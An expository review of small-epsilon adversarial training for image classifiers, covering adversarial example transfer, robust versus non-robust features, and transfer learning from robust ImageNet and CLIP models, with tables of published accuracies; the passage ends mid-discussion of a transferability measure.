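# Small-epsilon adversarial training as a way to learn features shared across architectures and objectives

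## Background up to 2019: adversarial examples, robust features and adversarial training

Image classifiers trained to withstand very small worst-case changes to their inputs appear to learn features that many ordinary classifiers also use, including classifiers with a different architecture or training objective. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) based this claim on experiments in which images altered to mislead one such "slightly robust" network misled a wide range of other networks into the same wrong answer. Images altered to mislead an ordinary network of the same design did so much less often.

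The claim combines two older subjects. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly by optimisation so that a network misclassifies them. The second is whether separately trained networks learn the same features.

### Features, perturbations and transfer

A neural network classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. The last set before the decision is the representation layer. It holds 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network used throughout this literature. A linear classifier then takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Each unit of the representation layer is therefore a function that assigns a number to any image. These functions are the "features" discussed here. One feature might respond to fur and another to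 a pattern no human would notice.

Most of the results concern two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually process its images at 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the image's pixels to increase the network's error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Random noise of the same size seldom causes misclassification, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

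An untargeted perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes a network $F$ predict any class other than the true class $y$, so $F(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted perturbation must make $F$ predict a specific wrong class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "teapot" for a photograph of a dog, so $F(x+\delta) = t$. The attacker computes $\delta$ on a source network and can then test the altered image on a destination network, whose weights were not used to compute $\delta$. Class transfer occurs when the destination network also predicts $t$.

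Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, though this transfer was untargeted. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of this early work, ranks transfer from easiest to hardest: between networks of one architecture trained on different data, between different architectures trained for the same task, and between networks trained for different tasks. The survey also describes transfer between neural networks and quite different learning methods, such as logistic regression and decision trees. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues gave a geometrical account of transfer. They estimated that the adversarial perturbations for a network span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different networks share a significant fraction of it. They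 also constructed cases in which two classifiers do the same task but perturbations do not transfer between them.

According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), another survey, untargeted perturbations transfer easily between models of the same type, while targeted ones may well cause a second network to misclassify the input, but usually not as the target class $t$. The survey also describes a large-scale comparison in which targeted examples failed to transfer between neural network architectures.

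Targeted perturbations are more useful than untargeted ones for comparing networks. On ImageNet, an untargeted perturbation succeeds if the destination network gives any of 999 wrong answers, and two networks can both go wrong for unrelated reasons. A targeted perturbation succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong answer. Springer and colleagues argue that when a targeted perturbation transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many features the networks share, since a handful of very sensitive ones might be enough to change the decision.

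### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a labelled image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image by the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of that image. With the size of the change measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, the problem reads

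$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images, and $L$ for the loss. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The bound $\varepsilon$ is called the robustness parameter, or training ε. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the only allowed perturbation is zero, so the formula reduces to standard training. Mądry and colleagues ran their experiments with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value, but the work on slightly robust networks trains with $\ell_2$.

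Consider one training step on a photograph of a dog. The inner search begins at the unaltered image, with $\delta = 0$. The computer works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the image a fixed distance $\alpha$ that way. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, the procedure shrinks it back to length $\varepsilon$. In symbols,

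$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the shrinking operation, called projection. The search repeats this a few times; the name for the method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though here it climbs.

The outer update follows. It keeps the altered image fixed, keeps the label "dog", and adjusts the weights exactly as standard training would:

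$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. The procedure then throws $\delta$ away. When the same photograph comes round again the weights have changed, and the search has to start afresh against the new network. (In practice each step handles a batch of some hundred images at once.)

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps of length $\varepsilon/5$ for the inner search in its $\ell_2$ experiments. Together these steps cover up to $1.4\varepsilon$, so the search can reach the edge of the permitted region and still move along it. Each weight update requires seven extra passes through the network, so training takes roughly eight times the computation of standard training.

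Adversarial training updates the weights using the gradient at one altered image, but its goal is to minimise the maximum loss over all permitted images. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the maximising point is also a gradient of the maximum. Real networks are not smooth everywhere, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, so the theorem supports the procedure but does not guarantee that it works.

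The other worry is that the inner search misses much worse perturbations, since "the worst change" in adversarial training always means the worst change the search can find. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around a single image. The searches ended at many different points with nearly the same loss, and there were no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust against PGD is robust against any attack that uses gradients, but granted that there might be isolated, much worse points that such attacks do not find.

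### How small a small ε is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.07 of a grey level, on a scale of 0 to 255. The table converts other sizes in the same way, giving the root-mean-square change per value.

| Bound | Image size | $\ell_2$ length | Average change per value, in grey levels |
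|---|---|---|---|
| Training ε of 0.03 | 224 × 224 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Training ε of 0.1 | 224 × 224 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Training ε of 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Training ε of 3 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 2 |
| Training ε of 0.5 | 32 × 32 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Attack budget of 16/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 224 × 224 | up to about 24 | up to 16 |

On ImageNet, "slightly robust" refers to a training ε between roughly 0.03 and 1. Saving a picture in an ordinary image file rounds its pixel values to whole grey levels, which moves it by about 0.44 in $\ell_2$ length, more than four times a training ε of 0.1. This rounding does no harm because its errors point in no particular direction, whereas a perturbation of length 0.1 can do harm because an adversarial search chooses its direction and the change need not be spread evenly. If the whole change went into one colour value of one pixel, it would amount to about 25 grey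 levels.

The same ε allows a larger average change per value in a smaller image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so training with an ε of 0.5 allows a slightly larger average change there than an ε of 3 does on ImageNet. By this measure, 0.5 is a large ε for CIFAR-10.

The last row of the table gives the attack budget, which limits how far an image may be altered when testing whether a perturbation transfers. It is separate from training ε, which describes how a network was trained. In the main experiments of Springer and colleagues, the source network might have a training ε of 0.1 while the attack budget was 16/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets every colour value move by 16 grey levels. Measured in $\ell_2$, such a perturbation can be about 240 times as large as any the source network was trained to withstand. The budget has to exceed what the source network resists because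 a perturbation must change that network's prediction before it can transfer the wrong class to another network.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Before 2019, many researchers regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by statistical flukes in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that these examples come from features that predict the class well. Standard training rewards a network for using any signal that correlates with the label, and some of those signals are so faint that a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

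Their definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is a function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

which is to say that it correlates with the label. It is a robust feature if, for some $\gamma > 0$, the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

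$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\inf_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} f(x+\delta)\, y\,\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

The average is again over labelled images from $\mathcal{D}$. The permitted changes here are those of $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$, though the definition also works for other sets of changes. A non-robust feature is useful, meaning that it predicts the class on unmodified images, but it fails the second test because an adversary can flip the correlation.

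A linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with usefulness $\rho$ illustrates these definitions. The most damaging change of length $\varepsilon$ is in the direction $-yw$ and lowers $y \cdot f$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the correlation under attack is $\rho - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If $\rho = 0.3$ and $\|w\|_2 = 1$, the feature is robust at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where this correlation is 0.2, but non-robust at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where it is $-0.2$. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on $\varepsilon$, and a very small $\varepsilon$ makes only the most fragile features non-robust.

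Ilyas and colleagues worked this out more fully for a toy problem in which the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points (Gaussian distributions) with opposite means and the same spread. The best standard classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. A measurement that hardly varies within a class can thus carry great weight even if the two classes differ in it by very little, and such a measurement is the easiest one to push across. Adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ by

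$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero at $\varepsilon = 0$ and grows with $\varepsilon$. Suppose that $1/\lambda$ is 0.1. A measurement with variance 1 gets a new variance of 1.19, and its weight falls by about a sixth. One with variance 0.01 gets 0.137, and its weight falls to less than a thirteenth of what it was. The derivation holds for Gaussian data and a slightly relaxed version of the problem, so it can only suggest what happens in a deep network. It does make plain that training ε works as a dial. Turning it up discounts fragile signals first and most.

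Ilyas and colleagues concede that the formal definitions have a gap. A feature that mixes a robust signal with a fragile one would count as useful and non-robust even if the fragile part predicts nothing. They argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the full explanation, because a network trained only on the fragile parts would fail on new images.

### Two altered training sets

Those experiments modified a training set so that only one kind of feature could predict the label, then trained a new network on it using standard training.

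To isolate robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a training ε of 0.5. They then altered images by what is here called representation inversion. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$ as the target, and draw another image at random from the training set as the seed. Let $g$ be the map from an image to the robust network's representation layer. Starting at the seed, change the pixels by gradient descent so as to solve

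$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

After 1,000 steps, the robust network represents the altered seed $x_r$ almost as it represents the target $x$. The altered seed goes into the new training set with the target's label $y$. The features that the robust network uses have nearly the same values on $x_r$ as on $x$, so they still predict $y$. The image's other features come from the seed, which was chosen without regard to $y$, so on average they don't predict $y$. This argument assumes that gradient descent doesn't change the features the robust network doesn't use, which nobody can check directly.

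A control experiment repeated the procedure with a standard network supplying $g$. The resulting images looked more like their seeds than their targets, because a small change to the seed was enough to bring its representation close to the target's.

The next table gives each network's accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, both on unaltered images and against perturbations of two sizes.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack of $\ell_2$ length 0.25 | Attack of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 |
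|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.5), original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images inverted on the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images inverted on a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The main result is in the third row, for a network trained without adversarial examples. It classified almost half the test images correctly under an attack that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to below 5%. Since both networks were trained by the same method, much of the vulnerability comes from the data and its features. However, the robustness transferred only partly. Under the smaller attack, the network's accuracy was 77% on its own altered training images, 62% on altered test images and 48% on ordinary test images, so part of the shortfall comes from imperfect generalisation and part from the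 altered images' unusual appearance.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of other architectures on the altered images, to check that the images did not merely encode the first network's weights, and got the same results. This shows that another architecture can learn from what one network's representation layer preserves, which is relevant to whether architectures share features.

The second training set isolates non-robust features. For each image $x$ of class $y$, Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class $t$, computed a small targeted perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as $t$, and labelled the altered image $t$. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.5. To a human the whole set looks mislabelled, with an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They made one version with $t$ chosen at random and another in which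 $t$ was always the next class after $y$ in the list. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on the original, correctly labelled test images. Besides CIFAR-10 they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
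| Relabelled, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet if the classes were equally common. The networks had learned something true about cats from pictures of dogs and other things labeled "cat". The perturbations are the only plausible source, apart from a little robust-feature signal that Gabriel Goh showed leaks into the random version of the dataset.

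Under the fixed rule, every picture that looks like class $y$ carries the label of the next class. This is a harsher test because robust features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that relied on appearance would label each test image one class too far along and score close to zero. The CIFAR-10 network made that mistake on 16.2% of test images and was right on 43.7%. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, the trained network was right on 5.8% and one class too far along on 65.5%. A change of length 0.5 seldom alters a robust network's answer, so those perturbations carried little information about the new class, and the trained network relied on what the pictures showed.

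The figures show that standard image datasets contain fragile signals that generalise, and that networks learn them even when robust signals are available. The figures do not show that every adversarial example exploits such signals, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim this. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which no network could learn anything useful about the target class.

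### From shared weaknesses to shared features

The same account offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Non-robust features belong to the data, so two networks trained on samples from the same source will probably both learn them, and a perturbation that manipulates such a feature will affect both networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class version of the relabelled set, with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. When an architecture learned well from those perturbations, ordinary networks of that architecture were also easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, both untargeted and targeted, presumably because the architecture tends to use the same fragile features as the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's results are consistent with this, since the perturbations he built not to transfer were also the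 ones from which a new network learned nothing.

Five architectures are a small sample, and the result is a matter of degree, since some architectures resemble the ResNet-50 in this respect more than others do. Targeted perturbations also mostly failed to transfer between architectures. If all networks learned the same non-robust features and used them in the same way, a perturbation that makes one network classify an image as a teapot should make the others do so too. So any two standard networks may well share some non-robust features while each also relies on others of its own.

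Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already asked, in *Convergent Learning*, whether separately trained networks that perform equally well learn "radically different sets of features" or largely the same ones. The idea that they learn largely the same features later became known as universality. Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, all closely modelled on AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. The networks differed only in their random initial weights and were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then recorded how strongly every unit responded to each ImageNet validation image, and looked for the unit in another network whose responses correlated best with those of each unit in the first.

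In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Average agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. For many units, agreement fell further when the method had to give each unit a different partner. One possible reason is that networks may divide the same features among different numbers of units, with one using six units to represent faces and another five. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and that each also has rarer ones that the others lack. The networks differed in this way even though they had the same architecture, training set and objective.

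Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a much bolder form of universality in *Zoom In*, as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. They had studied individual units closely and found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in several image networks of different design, including networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features from early layers, far from the representation layer. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that would apply to every network. If it was mostly false, they would have to study a few important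 networks one at a time.

Olah and colleagues also explained why correlations of the kind that Li and colleagues measured cannot settle whether different networks learn the same features. A detector for the texture of fur and a detector for the body of a dog are different features, but their responses would correlate strongly because ordinary photographs of dogs contain both. Separating the two detectors requires images that contain one without the other.

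## 2020: adversarially trained networks as starting points for new tasks

In 2020 several groups asked whether adversarial training gives a network features that are useful beyond its original task. They tested this with transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one dataset, usually ImageNet, for another task, such as learning from a few thousand photographs to distinguish 100 kinds of aircraft. The experiments described so far instead took perturbations made for one network and applied them to another.

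Transfer learning has two main forms. In fixed-feature transfer, the network's weights stay frozen. Each new image passes through the network, and a new linear classifier learns to predict the new labels from the representation layer. If $g(x)$ is the representation of image $x$, the only quantities to learn are the classifier's weights $W$ and constants $b$:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(W g(x) + b,\; y)\big].$$

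Full-network fine-tuning also updates the weights inside $g$, starting from their ImageNet values. It usually gives higher accuracy, but fixed-feature transfer tests the features more directly, because $g$ stays frozen and training on the new task can't improve a poor representation.

### Accuracy on twelve datasets

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four architectures on ImageNet, each at ten values of ε from 0 to 5. The architectures were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and two versions of the ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They then tested both forms of transfer on twelve smaller datasets. They also released the networks, which Springer and colleagues used in their 2021 experiments.

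With the best architecture and ε for each dataset, robust networks had higher fixed-feature accuracy than standard networks on all twelve datasets. The largest gains were on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 81.2%, and on CIFAR-10, where it rose from 81.3% to 95.5%. On textures, flowers and pets, the gain was below 0.25 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the differences. Robust networks were ahead by three points on CIFAR-100 and by at most 1.4 points on any other dataset. They matched standard networks on cars and were slightly worse on flowers and pets.

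These comparisons allow a different ε for every dataset, so the effect of ε is clearer in the results for a single architecture. The next table gives fixed-feature accuracy in per cent for the ResNet-50, with its ImageNet accuracy in the first row. The last column gives the best of all ten values of ε, including some that are not in the table.

| Dataset | ε = 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Best ε |
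|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.8 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 0 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 | 1 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.4 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 0.1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 84.4 | 1 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 71.1 | 0.05 |
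| Cars | 44.5 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 60.8 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 3 |
| DTD (textures) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 57.7 | 0.01 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 83.9 | 0 |
| Food | 65.5 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 55.8 | 0.05 |
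| Pets | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 | 0.03 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 0.01 |

Accuracy improves greatly on the two CIFAR datasets, with the largest gains at ε = 3. On aircraft, cars and Caltech-101, it improves by two to five points at an ε between 0.5 and 1. On the other seven datasets, the best robust network is within about two points of the standard one, and a large ε lowers accuracy substantially.

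Fine-tuning the whole ResNet-50 gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | ε = 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 85.6 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 83.8 |
| Birdsnap | 73.4 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 90.0 |
| Caltech-256 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| Cars | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
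| CIFAR-100 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| DTD | 75.1 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Flowers | 96.7 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.2 |
| Food | 87.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| Pets | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 88.1 |
| SUN397 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 58.4 |

With ε = 0.1, the fine-tuned robust network beats the standard one on three datasets and falls slightly behind on nine. The conclusion that robust networks "match or improve" on standard ones therefore depends heavily on choosing ε, and sometimes the architecture, separately for each task.

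The result also depends on one network, the widest architecture, which produces most of the best robust scores. Its fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 57.7% at ε = 0 to 72.9% at ε = 0.01, while the same step changes accuracy in the other three architectures by between −0.7 and +2.1 points. A quirk in the standard version of the widest network would explain the jump at least as well as robustness does. The same network also supports Salman and colleagues' further finding that robust networks keep improving on downstream tasks as they get wider, while standard ones level off or get worse.

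### Why a less accurate network can do better

At an ε of 3, the ResNet-50 loses 13 points of accuracy on ImageNet but gains 21 on CIFAR-100. This is puzzling because earlier work on standard networks found that the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the better it did on new tasks.

Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each improve performance on new tasks, but that adversarial training increases robustness while lowering accuracy. To test this, they fixed ε at 3 and trained six other architectures, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41% to 66%. The more accurate networks did better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in their CIFAR-10 results, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures. So accuracy still matters among equally robust networks. This doesn't explain what robustness adds, or why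 it adds so much more on some datasets than on others.

Image resolution seems to be a large part of the answer. Enlarging a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block of about 50 or 60 pixels, so the $\ell_2$ distance between two images grows seven or eight times. A network can then ignore changes of $\ell_2$ length 3 and still tell the enlarged images apart. In a photograph that was already large, the detail that separates two species of bird may amount to a change of length 3 or less, which the network has learned to ignore.

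Salman and colleagues checked this by shrinking all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The curves of accuracy against ε then looked much like those for CIFAR. On flowers, where the standard ResNet-50 had been the best, an ε of 3 raised fixed-feature accuracy from 66.7% to 78.3%. On pets, an ε of 1 raised it from 54.0% to 70.2%. They don't regard the explanation as proven. Standard networks may instead perform poorly on blurred images, in which case part of the CIFAR advantage reflects tolerance of blur rather than generally better features.

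The same caution applies to *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), in which Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues studied transfer to tasks with few labelled images. All six of their datasets consist of small images that they had to enlarge. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with three robust ones. The best robust network had an $\ell_2$ training ε of 3 and an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9%, against 76.1% for the standard network. They froze most of each network and retrained its last few blocks on random subsets of the new data, fine-tuning 14,400 networks in all. The table shows the results with three blocks retrained.

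| Dataset | Training images | Standard | Robust (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,600 | 79.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100 | 23.5% | 37.9% |
| SVHN | 1,600 | 62.1% | 77.8% |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 100 | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| KMNIST | 1,600 | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| KMNIST | 60,000 | 98.1% | 98.4% |

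The advantage is large when labels are scarce but nearly disappears when they are plentiful. With all the data, a network trained from scratch beats both pretrained networks on SVHN and KMNIST.

Utrera and colleagues also trained a network on images with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations. This network did better on new tasks than the standard network but clearly worse than the adversarially trained ones. So some of the benefit comes from tolerating small changes in general, but more comes from training against the worst ones. In another test, they estimated which CIFAR-10 training image most influenced the prediction for each test image. The two images had the same label in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. They take this as a sign that robust features group images by what they depict.

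### Adversarial training as a loss of information

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, offer a theoretical account. Treat the representation $z$ of an image $x$ as slightly random, and measure how far its distribution shifts when the image changes by $\delta$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when two distributions are the same. For small changes,

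$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the sensitivity of the representation in its most sensitive direction. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher information matrix.) Adversarial training pushes $\lambda_1$ down, so the representation carries less of the information that small changes to the image can alter. Random noise of the same length puts the average sensitivity over all directions in place of $\lambda_1$. If the network is very sensitive in only a few of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 directions, the average is tiny. This would explain why random noise helped less in the experiment of Utrera and colleagues.

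Adversarial training lowers the "effective" information in a network, yet an image can still be reconstructed fairly well from a robust network's representation. Terzi and colleagues reconcile the two by arguing that the details are still present but the classifier doesn't use them. They define effective information as whatever survives when noise is added to the weights, with most of the noise on weights that matter little to the task. A new classifier with a different task can still use the details that the original classifier ignores.

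If so, robust features should help most on tasks unlike the original one. In their experiments, they retrained the linear classifier and one normalisation layer before it. A robust ImageNet network with an ε of 3 scored 76.9% on house numbers, against 50.5% for a standard one. It did worse than the standard network on birds (35.9% against 53.6%), cars (40.5% against 50.1%) and dogs (66.3% against 88.4%). The dog pictures come from ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 also did worse on cars and birds at an ε of 3.

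Task distance and image resolution probably both matter, but they are hard to separate in these results because the "distant" datasets are mostly the ones with small images. Robust features help on CIFAR-10 even though it shows ordinary animals and vehicles, much like ImageNet, which suggests that resolution matters. But in a comparison that started from CIFAR-100 and used only small images, the robust network scored 15 points higher than the standard one on house numbers and almost six points lower on CIFAR-10, a difference that distance can explain but resolution cannot.

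The theory also fits large values of ε better than small ones. Terzi and colleagues expected adversarial training to shrink the overall size of the weights, but it did so only for ε above 1, so they suspected that there were two regimes. Deng, Zhang and colleagues later proved for a simplified model, in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021), that adversarial training on the source data gives a better representation for the new task.

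### Image–text encoders in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work starts from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned web images to give a picture and its caption similar representations. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short caption for each class, which is called zero-shot classification.

Adversarial training usually lowers CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), robust versions of CLIP had somewhat lower zero-shot accuracy in a comparison on 13 datasets. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and visual question answering on naturally occurring difficult images, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adversarial images that distort the encoder's representations during fine-tuning, and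 penalising these shifts markedly improved accuracy on unaltered images. The most favourable result is in *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which trained CLIP adversarially from the start instead of adding a short adversarial phase at the end. It reports that the network kept its zero-shot ability, matching ordinary training but not improving on it as in the 2020 results.

More training data may not prevent adversarial pretraining from lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that this loss can occur in a much simplified transformer even with unlimited data.

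These results don't overturn those of 2020, because the tests differ in two ways. First, zero-shot classification needs the image representations to stay matched to the captions, and adversarial fine-tuning can spoil that match while leaving features that a new linear classifier could use. Second, the perturbations are large. *AdPO* (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder with $\ell_\infty$ bounds of 2/255 and 4/255, and notes that larger training perturbations often lower accuracy on clean images. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these bounds allow $\ell_2$ changes of up to about 3 and 6. The ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues also lost accuracy on most datasets in this range, so the CLIP results are weak evidence either way about training with ε near 0.1.

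### Useful features and shared features

High downstream accuracy shows that a simple classifier can identify the new classes from one network's representation. It doesn't show whether other networks have the same features. One network might recognise aircraft by their outline and another by the arrangement of windows and engines, and the two could score equally well. Springer and colleagues later proposed that slightly robust networks do well downstream because many networks share their features, but the accuracies would look the same if each robust network had useful features of its own.

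The closest attempt in 2020 to connect the two subjects was by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. They ask whether perturbations that carry over from one network to another indicate that the first network's features will serve the second network's task. Their first measure compares the damage done to network $f_2$ by two perturbations of equal size, $\delta_1$, the worst for $f_1$, and $\delta_2$, the worst for $f_2$ itself:

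$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\ell\big(f_2(x),\, f_2(x+\delta_1)\big)}{\ell\big(f_2(x),\, f_2(x+\delta_2)\big)}\right].$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the output moves. A value of 1 means that the borrowed perturbation does as much damage as any could.

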